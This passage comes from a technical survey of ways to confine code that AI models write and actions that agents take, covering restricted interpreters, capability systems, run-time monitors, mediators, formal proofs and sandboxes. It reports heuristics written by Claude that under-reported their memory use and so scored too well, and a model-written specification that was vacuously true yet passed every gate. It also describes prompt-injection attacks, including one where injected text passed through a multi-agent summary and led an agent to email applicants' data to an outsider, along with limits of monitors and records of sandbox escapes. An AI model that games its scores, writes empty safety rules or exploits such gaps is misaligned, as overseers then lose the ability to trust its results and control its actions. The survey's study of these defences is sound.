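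The cause was one memory-safety defect, which let the attacker run arbitrary code on the server. The defect involved a small part of Monty marked `unsafe`, where Rust's compiler does not guarantee memory safety. Pydantic fixed it in version 0.0.16 and re-audited the other `unsafe` parts. It also paid $300 for a weakness in the contest's virtual file system that did not expose the secret.

The result reflects badly on Monty's implementation but not on its design. The attacker found that the interpreter's own code mishandled memory, but found no operation left in the language by mistake. The proof of CertrBPF is meant to rule out such memory errors for a much smaller machine. Colvin expects more minor defects to turn up in Monty.

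A second round began on 30 May 2026 with a prize of $10,000. Hugging Face and Prefect, which both run model-written code in Monty, helped pay for it. Pydantic's *Hack Monty*, last reviewed on 10 August, gives no result for that round. It announces a third round against a remote service, again with no second sandbox behind the interpreter.

Monty's language has also grown. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Pydantic Monty secure Python interpreter for AI agents*, version 0.0.3 did not support class definitions, generators or most of the standard library. Pydantic's current examples import modules for dates, JSON data and file paths. Each addition makes a model's first attempt more likely to run, but also gives a hostile program more interpreter code to attack.

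#### The robot machine

CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, also runs a subset of Python in its own interpreter. Flerlage and colleagues replaced only half of the interpreter and kept Python's standard compiler. This saved them from writing a parser, but it adds a large existing one to the code that has to be trusted. They say their machine isolates the programs, but they report tests only of the robot's tasks, not attempts to break out.

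Their results also show that models can write invalid programs even in a familiar language. Almost all of Kimi-K2.5's programs followed the system's rules, but only 54 per cent of GPT-5-nano's did on one task.

### A language with the dangerous parts missing

Anvil is a much smaller language. It belongs to Vulcan, a system in which models write heuristics, the rules of thumb that computers use to manage their resources. A cache, for example, keeps copies of items in fast storage, and when it is full, a heuristic picks one to drop. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027), in *VULCAN*, first let Claude Opus 4.5 write cache heuristics without any restrictions, and the code had serious faults:

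- In a search of 50 rounds, several heuristics, including the best one, under-reported their own memory use. They claimed 16 bytes per item and used up to 40, so the cache held more than it should have and scored too well.
- Of ten heuristics that a coding agent wrote, four changed counters that they were only supposed to read.
- One of the ten freed the same piece of memory twice. The tests never triggered this error, so a developer who relied on them would have deployed it.

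Vulcan leaves the collection of data and the carrying out of decisions to code written by people. The model writes only a function that returns a number. The number may be a setting, such as how many servers to run, or it may be a score for one candidate, in which case trusted code compares the scores and makes the choice. In Anvil's style, which resembles C++, a heater function might look like this:

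```
double heater_power(double room) {
    double power = (21 - room) * 10;
    return anvil::max(power, 0);
}
```

The function cannot call `set_heater`. Trusted code passes the temperature to the function, receives a number and sets the heater. The trusted code can reject any number above 100.

Anvil has numbers, arithmetic, conditions, loops with a limit and a few mathematical functions. Dwivedula and colleagues match each thing it leaves out to a safety property:

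| Left out of Anvil | Errors that a program can no longer make |
|---|---|
| Pointers and arrays | Reading or writing outside its memory; using or freeing memory that it has already freed |
| Heap allocation (requesting memory while running) and data kept between calls | Using more and more memory over time; damaging stored data |
| Recursion and loops without a limit | Running forever |

The Anvil compiler rejects any program that does not fit the grammar and translates the rest into C, which takes less than a second. An ordinary C compiler then produces machine code, so the program runs at full speed without an interpreter. One argument about the grammar applies to every program that fits it, as the proof for the heater machine did for that machine's programs.

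This argument is stronger than any that can be made for a filter on Python, because there are few constructs and the Anvil compiler has only about 3,500 lines. It still requires both that compiler and the C compiler to be correct. None of the properties covers division by zero, which can crash a C program, and a loop that is certain to end may still take too long.

#### The condition on external functions

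A good heuristic usually needs some history, such as the average temperature over the past hour, but an Anvil program cannot store anything. It can call external functions written in C or C++ that do. The Anvil compiler sees only each function's name and the types of its arguments and result, which must all be single values. The guarantee is therefore conditional:

```
if   the program fits the Anvil grammar, and
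     every external function linked to it is memory-safe,
     does not leak memory and always finishes,
then the program is memory-safe, does not leak memory and always finishes
```

Vulcan supplies a set of these functions, about 1,000 lines of C++ in total, which keep averages, percentiles and recent values. Every task uses the same functions, so people need to check them only once.

The condition is hard to meet because the functions must be safe for any arguments an Anvil program might pass. For example, `get_kth` returns one value from a stored list of recent values. If a program requests the millionth value in a list of 18, only `get_kth` can prevent a read outside the list. Anvil has no arrays, but its programs still depend on arrays in the trusted code and on bounds checks like the heater machine's.

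#### Results with the smaller language

Dwivedula and colleagues used Vulcan on three kinds of problem. The first is choosing when to run a job with a deadline on cheap cloud machines that the provider may take back at any moment, and when to run it on reliable, expensive ones. The second is choosing which data to move to the fast part of a computer's memory when the rest is slow. The third is choosing what to drop from a cache.

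| Task | Compared with human-designed heuristics | Compared with unrestricted search |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud machines, one region | 4.9 times the savings of the best earlier heuristic | 1.7 times the savings |
| Cloud machines, several regions | Cheaper in 4 of 6 scenarios | About 7 per cent smaller savings |
| Cache | Best in 2 of 32 set-ups, in the top three in 13 | No direct comparison |
| Fast and slow memory | 14.2 per cent better on one workload and level on the others | No direct comparison |

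The one-region result is the most striking because the restricted model beat the unrestricted one with the same search budget. Across 21,600 simulated jobs, the new heuristic saved an average of $7.12 per job compared with a simple one. The search cost $11. Dwivedula and colleagues suggest that a smaller language leaves fewer useless programs to try. That is plausible, but the comparison appears to rest on one search of each kind, so the result may be partly due to luck.

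With several regions, the restrictions worsened the results. The heuristic has to decide whether and where to move a job, and Vulcan splits these decisions between two functions. The function that decides whether to move a job cannot take account of how attractive the destinations are, which may explain some of the 7 per cent.

The cache results are more modest than the paper's headline claim of up to halving the miss ratio. In nearly all of the 32 set-ups, at least one human-designed heuristic did as well as the generated ones or better. The headline figure comes from an example in which the cache lacked 35.4 per cent of the requested items, compared with 73.4 per cent under a well-known heuristic called SIEVE. The generated heuristics also took about 13 times as long to run as the simplest standard one, which drops the item that has gone unused longest.

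Too tight a restriction removed almost all of the benefit. In one trial, a standard heuristic picked eight items and the model's function could only choose which of them to drop. The best result reduced cache misses by 0.05 to 7.76 per cent, compared with 0.04 to 7.53 per cent for the standard heuristic alone. In the one-region cloud task, the heuristic saved about 2.6 times as much with the external functions as without them. A small language can thus support good programs if the host supplies enough functions, but people have to write and check each one.

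Preparing a task took 62 to 104 lines of code, and the same 74 lines worked for all 32 cache set-ups. Anvil suits a scheduler or a heater, where the decision can be reduced to a number. A script that looks up customers and emails each of them a summary needs text and lists, which Anvil lacks. The script's author would have to use something like Monty and accept a larger interpreter.

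## Listing the permitted actions and checking each one

Even in an interpreter with no flaws, a script that emails each customer a summary can send one customer's summary to another, because none of the interpreter's rules covers the email address.

Several research groups would therefore let the program only request actions, which trusted code then performs or refuses. The best argument for this design is that a program can affect the outside world only through its actions. The email script may reach its `send_mail` call by thousands of paths, but one check at the call covers them all. That check examines a single address instead of every address the script might compute, and it can still stop the email from being sent.

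The drawback is that somebody has to define which actions are acceptable. The definition may be just a list of function names, or it may also cover the arguments, the request that led to the action, or the origin of the data.

### Starting with no access

Most programs start with all the access of the person who runs them. A word processor, for example, can usually open every file its user can, although it needs only one. In 1966 Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described a system in which a process has no access by default and can use only the resources for which it holds a capability.

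Some processors enforce this rule in hardware. Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues (2026), in *Cerisier*, study a mathematical model of such a machine, where a capability for memory has four parts:

```
(p, b, e, a)     p     what the holder may do, such as read or write
                 b, e  where the region begins and ends
                 a     the address it points to now
```

A load succeeds only if p allows reading and b ≤ a < e. An ordinary number never works as an address. A program can make a new capability only from one it already holds, and the new one never has more authority than the original. Rousseau and colleagues build on an earlier proof that arbitrary code on this machine cannot exceed the authority of the capabilities it has access to. Like the heater machine's theorem, that proof covers every program.

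In an interpreter, the table of host functions has the same purpose, and the host can fill it differently for each task.

McCann (2026), in *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors*, goes further and removes every function that has an effect. The system runs workflows made up of model calls and other steps. Each step compiles to WebAssembly and may import only functions from a fixed list. A step that needs a web page calls a function that adds a description of the request to an output list. After the step ends, a trusted interpreter goes through the output list, checks permissions, performs the requests it allows and records them. The firmware programs of Bergeron and Gorna return their effects in a similar way.

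Before a step runs, a gate reads the compiled module's import section and rejects the module if any import is not on the list. The check took 39 to 42 microseconds for the four steps McCann tested. An earlier version of his system checked imports on Erlang's virtual machine, and he counts five kinds of bypass for that check. WebAssembly has no instructions for any of them. The gate also requires a signed certificate, but because it checks the imports itself, the signature probably helps auditing more than isolation.

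McCann's pen-and-paper proofs assume that five parts are correct: the WebAssembly engine, the listed functions, the list itself, the gate and the interpreter that performs the effects. A listed function that secretly wrote to a file would break the guarantee. The design also makes programs more awkward to write. Requests go out only after a step ends, so a step cannot use the answers to its own requests. The email script would have to read the customers' data in one step and write its messages in another.

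### Limits on arguments

A list of permitted functions does not stop a program from calling one of them with a harmful value. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) adds limits on values for lamps, locks and other small devices. The device's maker writes a manifest, a file that lists each command's parameters, with their types, units and ranges, and the capability the command requires. A program on the host, called the Bridge, checks each call against the manifest before sending anything to the device. Some commands also offer a dry run, which predicts the result without changing anything.

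If a manifest limited the heater to between 0 and 100 per cent, the Bridge would reject the settings of 210 and −90 per cent from earlier examples, but would still accept 90 per cent in a room that was already too hot.

Yang tested the idea on a lamp with commands for brightness, a text label and rebooting. He gave five models prompts designed to cause trouble, and they made 675 calls. The models had no capability for rebooting, so the Bridge rejected all 138 of their attempts to reboot the lamp. Two versions of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to models, have no such capabilities and would have let all 138 through.

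The Bridge also rejected 125 of 160 calls (78 per cent) that followed an injected instruction. In 153 of the 160, the model had copied the injected text into the lamp's label, and limits on the label's length and pattern stopped 118 of these. Yang had added those limits after a smaller run in which every label got through, so the result partly reflects that adjustment. Out-of-range numbers caused less trouble, because models told to set the brightness to 200 mostly sent 100.

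A well-written description in OpenAPI, a format for web services, scored exactly the same as Yang's protocol, so the benefit comes from having limits at all. Yang argues for his own version because it needs only 27.6 KB of storage and 0.6 KB of memory on the device, far too little to run a web server. The checks added no measurable delay to a round trip of about 15.6 milliseconds.

These capabilities do not limit how often a program may use them. A program with permission to unlock a door can unlock it any number of times until the permission expires.

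### The confused deputy

In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write there. Users could name a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

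Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It had authority from both its operators and its user, and a file name didn't show which authority it should use. Capabilities solve this problem by requiring the user to pass a capability for the output file instead of a name, so a user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler.

Host functions are deputies too. `send_mail` uses the company's mail account for a script that has none, and Pydantic warns of the same danger in functions that read any file a program names. The host could give the script a set of customer records and make `send_mail` accept one of those records instead of an address. The script could then email only those customers, although it could still send one customer's summary to another.

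### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider worked out in 2000 how much run-time checks can achieve in principle. He considered monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program before a step that would break a policy. At any moment such a monitor has seen only the beginning of a run, so it can enforce a policy only if two things are true:

```
if a run has broken the policy, no continuation can repair it
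if a run breaks the policy, it does so after some finite number of steps
```

Policies of this kind are called safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. "Never send a summary to anyone who is not a customer" is a safety property because the monitor can stop the program just before it sends the forbidden email.

"Every customer eventually receives a summary" is a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen. A script that has sent nothing after a million steps might still send every summary in the next few. The monitor can therefore never determine that the script has failed, and stopping the script would not send the emails anyway.

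A requirement with a deadline, such as "Every customer receives a summary within 1,000 steps", is a safety property because the monitor can detect at step 1,000 whether the script has broken it. If it has, the monitor can only stop the script and report the failure. Jay Ligatti and colleagues later studied monitors that can also insert actions, such as switching off a heater at the end of a run.

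Schneider also showed that monitors cannot enforce some secrecy policies, because checking them requires comparing different possible runs. For example, determining whether one customer's data influenced an email to another requires working out what the script would have written if the data had been different.

### Comparing each action with the request

The mediator that Hu and colleagues propose checks whether an action is the one that somebody asked for. In their example, the kernel tells a disk driver to write eight blocks, starting at block 100, from a memory buffer called B. The driver has no access to the disk and has to go through four stages:

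1. Observe. The driver asks which slots in the disk's command queue are free. The mediator answers and adds a token, which the driver cannot forge. The token is valid only for this request, for a limited time and for the state that the driver has just seen.
2. Propose. The driver submits a complete disk command together with the token.
3. Validate. The mediator takes a lock so that nothing changes in the meantime. It checks the token and compares the command with the kernel's request.
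4. Commit. The mediator sends the command to the disk itself, reads the result and records both.

Suppose the driver proposes to write to block 200 instead:

| Part of the command | Kernel's request | Driver's proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Write | Write | Correct |
| First block | 100 | 200 | Wrong, so the mediator rejects the command |
| Number of blocks | 8 | 8 | Correct |
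| Source | Buffer B | Buffer B | Correct |
| Queue slot | Any free slot | A free slot | Permitted |

A permission check would accept this command because block 200 is a valid place to write. The hardware that limits the device's memory access would accept it too, because buffer B is the right buffer and that hardware never receives block numbers. An earlier kind of driver monitor compares commands with a description of safe device behaviour, but it has no record of the kernel's request. The mediator has that record, so it can catch the error by comparing the requested block, 100, with the block in the command, 200.

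Validation uses up the token whether or not the command passes, so a driver cannot carry out the same request twice. The driver cannot misreport the result either, because the mediator gets it from the disk. The specification lists the three possible results of a write: success, an error that changes nothing, and a partial write.

Checking each action guarantees that the actions performed so far are always the beginning of a sequence the specification allows. This is a safety property in Schneider's sense, and Hu and colleagues explicitly exclude liveness. A hostile driver can propose nothing or always choose the worst permitted slot, so the system needs a deadline and a fallback.

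Since the position paper has no implementation, nobody knows how much the lock would slow a fast disk, or how often a driver would have to start again because its token was out of date. Hu and colleagues do not claim that a mediator is smaller than the tools a proof would need. They also leave open how to show that the code translating approved commands into device signals is correct.

### When a mediator is possible

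Hu and colleagues give six conditions for such a mediator. Their examples are disk commands, which meet the conditions, and the block writes a file system produces, which mostly do not.

| Condition | What it requires | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Each action shows which operation it belongs to | The interface |
| Observable inputs | The mediator has all the information that the rule depends on | The interface |
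| Correlatability | The mediator can group actions by operation and put them in order | Mostly the interface |
| Completeness | Every change to the outside world goes through the mediator | Engineering |
| Enumerable outcomes | The specification lists every kind of result an action can have | Engineering |
| Explicit durability | The program has to ask for data to survive a crash | Engineering |

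Suppose a file system writes to a block that holds part of a directory. The write may be part of creating, deleting or renaming a folder, and the mediator cannot tell which from the block alone. It also cannot tell who asked for the change, so it cannot check that person's permissions. If several operations are in progress, their writes arrive mixed together without labels. To sort them out, the mediator would have to reconstruct most of the file system, which would make it as complicated as the code it checks.

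The mediator should therefore check actions at the level at which people write the rules. In a file system, it should check requests to create or rename a folder before they become block writes. For the email script, it should check "send this summary to this customer" rather than the network packets that carry the message.

Even at the right level, some mediators have to track more than others. A disk driver's mediator needs to track only the queue, the outstanding requests and the permitted buffers, while a file system's mediator would need its own record of every folder and a checksum for every file.

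### Proving the checks for any model

A mediator is also a program and may have defects. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove the checks correct for one small mediator, the main loop of PocketFlow, which receives an action from a model and carries it out. PocketFlow is a framework of about 100 lines for building AI agents.

The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. It represents the model as a function with no code. Dafny can use only the fact that this function returns some value of type `Action`, so the proof must hold for every such value, whether the model is capable, badly trained or hostile.

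The theorem relates an abstract description of the framework to its implementation. It has two assumptions:

In the description, every step obeys the policy, whatever sequence of actions the model chooses (A1). Every step of the implementation matches a step of the description with the same action, and if the description's step obeys the policy, so does the implementation's (A2).

Then in the implementation, every step obeys the policy,
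whatever sequence of actions the model chooses.
```

The proof applies to any sequence of actions. The description and the implementation start in matching states, and by A2 each step of the implementation has a corresponding step in the description. Those corresponding steps form a run of the description with the same actions, so by A1 they all satisfy the policy. By A2, the implementation's steps then satisfy it too. Dafny checked both assumptions for PocketFlow.

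The theorem applies to a real system only if every effect goes through the checked loop, a condition that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. No proof establishes this condition. If the agent can also reach the network through an ordinary Python call, the theorem does not cover that call. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the framework inside a conventional sandbox.

The test case has four kinds of action, and its policy has three rules. The agent may read files only inside its workspace directory, call only listed tools and take only a limited number of steps. These rules closely resemble the heater machine's rules on memory, host functions and fuel, but apply to larger operations.

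Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs for two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents. Each of the four runs used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Dafny verified each path through an agent in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. These times are encouraging, but Moon and Varshney have not yet tried a framework with dozens of actions, which would need many more cases.

### A specification that protected nothing

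A model that writes both a specification and its proof might write a specification that is trivially true. Moon and Varshney therefore put each specification through three tests, which they call gates. It had to be valid Dafny code, the proof had to fail when they removed most of its content, and the proof had to fail when a model introduced a plausible mistake. They also normally hid the implementation from the model that wrote the safety rules, so it could not simply describe what the code already did.

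They also ran the process without that precaution, for comparison. The document agent was supposed to read only documents on an approved list. The template for the safety rules had a record of file reads and a record of tool calls, but none for documents. The model that could not see the code treated each document as a tool call, so the rule about listed tools ended up protecting the documents. The model that could see the code recognised that documents were not tool calls and left that record empty. The rule then became:

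```
every call in the record is on the approved list
the record is always empty
```

If a record is empty, a rule about every item in it is true whatever the agent does. This specification did not restrict which documents the agent could read, but Dafny verified it, and it passed all three gates because they tested other parts of the proof.

The fault appeared only in the comparison runs, but it is still worrying because none of the automatic checks distinguished the useful specification from the useless one. Moon and Varshney suggest adding a test that each rule applies to something that can happen. This test would catch an empty record, but not a rule that is too weak.

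### Why a shell defeats the list

Suppose one of a framework's four actions is `run_shell(command)`, which passes a line of text to the operating system's command shell. The theorem would still hold, and Dafny could still prove that the agent performs only listed actions. But a shell can read files, send data over the network and start other programs, so the agent could do almost anything its user account allows. Moon and Varshney note that a general `eval` function has the same effect.

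A shell command is itself a program, so a mediator that inspects one before running it faces the same problem as a static verifier, in a language that nobody designed for verification. This is a serious limitation for coding agents, which do much of their work through a shell. Narrow actions such as `count_lines(file)` avoid the problem because the mediator only has to check one file name.

### Tracking where data came from

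An action can be on the list and have valid arguments even when a stranger chose one of them. Suppose a user asks an agent to remind Bob of a meeting, and Bob's address appears in a discussion channel where anyone can post. An attacker could post a false address there. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, because the agent acts with the user's authority on text that someone else wrote.

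CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented in 2025, deals with this in an interpreter. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. One model receives the user's request and writes a program in restricted Python, without ever seeing the data. Another model reads the data but has no tools. The program for Bob's reminder might be:

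```
posts   = read_channel("general")
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", posts)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it:

| Value | Source | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| `posts` | The channel | No |
| `address` | A model's reading of the channel | No |
| `"Meeting at 3pm"` | The user's request | Yes |

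False text in the channel can change `address`, but it cannot add a fourth line to the program, because the model that writes the program never reads the channel. If the program contains an `if` statement, the text may affect which branch runs, but the trusted model wrote both branches.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and either allows or refuses the call. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would refuse the last line even if the address really were Bob's, because the labels record only where a value came from. This caution follows from the limit that Schneider found. A single run cannot show whether the attacker's text changed the address, so the interpreter has to treat the address as untrusted.

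### Results and replies

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on teams of agents. One of them, Ilia Shumailov, had also worked on the original system. They used five models and extended AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and attacks for agents that use tools. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent when each agent used it. They had switched off the policies on data, so the reduction came entirely from keeping untrusted text away from the model that writes the program.

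CaMeL's protection does not carry over from single agents to teams. In a demonstration with three agents, all running CaMeL, one fetched job applicants' details from a database, a coordinator had them summarised, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. The coordinator put the summary into its instructions to the third agent, which treated everything in those instructions as trusted. A false instruction from the database therefore reached the third agent through the summary and made it email the applicants' details to an outsider.

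Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, which reduced the attack success rate to 0.0 per cent. Agents did somewhat worse at their tasks as a result, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a much larger loss of task completion with ordinary CaMeL. On a set of newly generated attacks, 17.5 per cent succeeded without a defence and 2.5 per cent with CaMeL, the lowest rate of any defence tested. But task completion with CaMeL was only 27.5 per cent. PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove injected text, let 7.5 per cent of attacks succeed and kept task completion at 90 per cent. All these figures are multiples of 2.5 per cent, which would fit a set of 40 cases. If so, CaMeL stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor. On a selection of older attacks, none succeeded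 even without a defence, because the underlying model was recent.

On these numbers, PromptArmor looks like the better choice for an agent that answers routine messages. That reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that can transfer money, because a filter that depends on a model's judgement can't guarantee that it will stop the next attack, and even one successful attack may be unacceptable.

Nikolaou and colleagues raise another objection, that CaMeL's policies examine one call at a time. A company may require an agent that handles security alerts to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. This is a liveness property, so a policy at the moment of a call cannot enforce it. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the program before it runs. It turns the program into a diagram of states and searches every path for one on which a ticket stays open. In the notation of temporal logic, the rule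 is:

```
AG ( open → AF closed )

AG   at every point on every path
AF   on every path, sooner or later
```

This does not contradict Schneider, since CaMeLoT analyses the whole program and his monitors only watch a run. If the search finds a bad path, CaMeLoT describes it to the model, which revises the program before any tool has run. Like other static checks, the method sometimes rejects a safe program. It does so because it treats a loop as able to repeat any number of times. The method also shows only that the program will call the function that closes the ticket, so the ticket will stay open if the ticket system is down at the time.

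### An instruction set made of agent actions

CaMeL needs a program that it can label, but *From Craft to Kernel* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies labels to agents that choose each action as they go. Its system, Arbiter-K, treats everything an agent does as one of 20 instructions. For example, `GENERATE` gets text from a model, `LOAD` retrieves stored information and `TOOL_CALL` runs a tool.

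Arbiter-K marks outside data and model output as tainted, along with anything computed from them. Tainted data may not reach a high-risk instruction, such as a change to a database, until a `VERIFY` instruction has cleared it. `VERIFY` can run a fixed check or ask a person for approval.

This instruction vocabulary is like the heater machine's, but its operations are far less precise. `SUB` always gives the same answer for the same numbers, while `GENERATE` may return any text. A short proof by cases is therefore hard to imagine, and the evidence for Arbiter-K comes from tests.

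Wen and colleagues replayed 1,914 unsafe actions to OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework. OpenClaw's own rules blocked 6.17 per cent of them, and adding Arbiter-K raised this to 92.95 per cent. The share of harmless actions allowed fell from 92.95 to 88.78 per cent. Most of the additional refusals involved messages to other people, calendar changes and handing work to another session.

The improvement is probably smaller in practice. The unsafe actions came from attacks that had already succeeded, so the low score for the existing rules is not surprising. Each test also ended at the dangerous step, so no agent or attacker could try something else. One group of rules blocked 93.0 per cent on its own, so the test gives little evidence that the remaining rules are needed.

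Arbiter-K also tries to make shell commands safe to check by parsing each one and assigning it a type and a risk level. It classified all 36 commands that appeared in the test attacks, but these used only 13 different command names. The prototype has 28,914 lines of Python, and a mistake in its command parser could cause a dangerous command to be labeled harmless and allowed through.

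## Whether the boundary belongs in the interpreter or the operating system

Arbiter-K has to parse each shell command to work out what it might do. An operating system can instead let the command run and block access to any file or connection that the process isn't permitted to use. Many engineers therefore leave the programming language unrestricted and confine the whole process. Others run the process in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

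### Ordinary Python in a confined process

*HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model controls robot arms by writing a few lines of ordinary Python at each turn. The code can call up to 14 tools for moving the arms, locating objects and checking the robot's state. It can also use the libraries NumPy, for array calculations, and OpenCV, for image processing. The system succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts on real two-armed robots.

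The code runs in a worker process that first uses two Linux features, Landlock and seccomp, to give up most of its own rights. Landlock limits the worker to its workspace and a few read-only directories, and blocks all TCP connections. Seccomp filters requests to the kernel and stops the worker from opening other network sockets, starting programs or interfering with other processes. Python also restricts imports to a list of modules, but Gao and colleagues write that such limits "give clear error messages but are not the boundary". Saveliev and colleagues took the same view of SeqMaestro's filter.

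The strength of this design is that it assumes the attacker already controls the worker. A hostile program that exploits a memory error in OpenCV still has only the worker's few rights, so nobody has to prove that Python or its libraries are safe. With Monty, an error in the interpreter can let a program escape. Monty also can't simply load NumPy, which is compiled C code written for the standard Python interpreter. HexaShell's sandbox needed only 806 lines of new code because the kernel enforces the restrictions.

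HexaShell is weaker evidence that robot programs need those libraries. On the main benchmark, without task-specific guidance, the model wrote no vision code of its own in nine out of ten attempts. Instead, it called the tools, which run in a separate process outside the sandbox. The model might have done as well with the same tools in a much smaller language. The paper's paired comparisons don't test this, because they vary the guidance, the model's effort and what the system remembers, but not the language.

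### A separate kernel for each job

Landlock and seccomp are part of the kernel that the confined program calls, so a defect elsewhere in that kernel can let the program bypass them. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine monitor, the program that simulates the hardware.

Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, gives each coding job a virtual machine with no network card. The agent can install packages and run any language it likes, but it reaches the outside only through a few channels to the host:

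- For a network connection, the host looks up the address and checks it. A destination that isn't on the list waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it.
- The agent never holds a real password or access key. It has a placeholder, which the host replaces with the real key only in requests to the service that the key belongs to.
- Changed files come back as a patch, and the host writes none of them until a separate program, the signer, has approved every one.

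The signer also signs a record of each decision, so an outsider can later check the record for tampering. Ghosh put all of this on the host because a hostile program inside the virtual machine could kill or deceive any monitor running beside it.

The system passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, but these are scripted attempts on one channel at a time. Ghosh says nobody has yet told a capable agent to try to escape. The first version also runs the virtual machine monitor without its jailer, a tool that would confine the monitor.

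Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, applies the same idea to coding agents on Apple computers. He treats the agent as the adversary, whether an injected instruction or the model's own error made it dangerous. He accepts that virtual machines isolate better than containers, which share the host's kernel. But he leaves open whether virtual machines also isolate better than the rule-based process sandbox built into macOS, since the answer depends on the threat.

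His main concern is that people don't use sandboxes at all. Of the 68 coding agent users in his survey, 26 currently ran their agents in a sandbox and 35 never had. The survey was informal, and a third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use among ordinary users is probably lower. Current and former sandbox users complained most about networking, setting everything up again and sharing files.

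SideKernel fixes many of these problems, partly by accepting risks. It automatically gives the agent access to the user's current folder, where the agent can read, change or destroy everything. Tracekit Box protects the same files by holding changes back as a patch, which takes more steps. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 of Prasakis's 23 tests, and the other three products passed 12. However, the tests check for convenient features and barely measure resistance to attack.

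### What the operating system leaves unprotected

An operating system controls files, connections and processes, and most harmful actions look normal at that level. If a script emails one customer's summary to another, the kernel handles a connection to the usual mail server. Ghosh admits the same limit in Tracekit Box, which restricts the hosts an agent may contact but not what it sends. Some permitted hosts fetch pages on request, so an agent could use them to pass data to a site that isn't permitted.

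A mediator can work behind either kind of boundary, which weakens this objection. HexaShell's worker sends each robot command to a separate process as a named function with arguments, much as a Monty program does. That process rejects commands to move an arm to a position it can't reach, and it stops the rest of the code if a motion stalls or the gripper drops something. The kernel keeps the worker from reaching the motors any other way.

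An interpreter's main advantage over the operating system is that it can track values inside a program. CaMeL's interpreter carries out every calculation, so it can label a value as untrusted and follow it through each one. At the operating system level, the same calculation is machine code changing bytes in memory.

The size of the trusted base is another argument against putting the boundary in the operating system. Linux has about 40 million lines of code, although most are drivers and other parts that any one machine never uses. RIOT's interpreter and preliminary checker have about 500. A server that runs Monty must also trust the Linux kernel, but a hostile program can reach less of that kernel through an interpreter. A heater program can cause only two kinds of request, and the host's own code makes both. A Python process can make any system call that its filter permits, with arguments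 of its choice, and the kernel code that handles any of those calls may have a defect.

A virtual machine reduces this exposure but adds another large program. Firecracker, the monitor in Tracekit Box, had about 50,000 lines of Rust when its developers described it in 2020. It also relies on the virtualisation code in the host's kernel.

On the smallest devices, the boundary has to be in the interpreter. Tracekit Box requires a Linux host with hardware support for virtual machines. CertrBPF's microcontrollers have neither Linux nor that hardware support, but an interpreter fits on them.

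### The record of defects

Ghosh and Prasakis both cite incidents in 2026 in which a laboratory's agents reached external systems from test or training environments. Every kind of sandbox in this comparison has had serious defects.

#### The eBPF verifier

Most of the dangerous errors in the verifier leave out a value that a register could hold, so the verifier approves a program that reads or writes kernel memory it should not reach. That access can give the program full control of the machine. Priya and colleagues found ten published vulnerabilities to examine for BeePL, and Keel's developers found 13 defects in the proof checker that Sun proposed to add.

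Major Linux distributions have responded by refusing eBPF programs from ordinary users by default. This protects a shared server from its users, but it does not protect an administrator who loads a scheduler written by a model, because administrators are still allowed to load eBPF programs.

#### WebAssembly engines

The best-documented record belongs to Wasmtime. On 9 April 2026 its maintainers, the Bytecode Alliance (2026), in *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories*, announced repairs for 12 defects at once:

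| Consequence | Number | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| A program could reach memory outside its sandbox | 2 | Critical |
| The engine could read or write outside the program's memory while converting text | 2 | Moderate |
| The engine could crash | 4 | Moderate |
| Compiled code could treat a number as the wrong type | 1 | Moderate |
| A program could read data left behind by the host or another program | 2 | Low |
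| The host's own code could use memory it had already freed, whatever the program did | 1 | Low |

Six of the 12 defects were in Wasmtime's two compilers, which supports the worry that a sandboxing compiler is a lot of code to trust. Neither of the two critical defects affected the default compiler on 64-bit x86 processors, the combination that most production systems have used.

One of the critical defects also shows how a proof can go out of date. Researchers had verified the default compiler's rules for translating instructions, but nobody had updated their model after a change in version 32. When the developers updated it, the verification detected the defect.

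In May 2026, Wasmtime's developers fixed a defect in a host function that let a program erase the contents of a file the host had not allowed it to write. Crichton (2026), in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21*, rated the defect high in severity. Memory checks would not have prevented it, even if proved correct.

Interpreters have such defects too. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmi package* lists a critical one from 2025 in Wasmi, a WebAssembly interpreter, that could let a program run its own code on the host.

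#### Subsets of Python and JavaScript

RestrictedPython, a filter in use for more than twenty years, had a flaw that let programs escape by using a permitted operation to reach a forbidden one. Its maintainers fixed the flaw in January 2025 by banning a recent addition to Python's grammar. The maintainer of vm2, a popular JavaScript sandbox, discontinued it in 2023 after a series of critical escapes. Monty avoids this kind of failure, but its first contest exposed a memory error.

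#### Kernels and virtual machines

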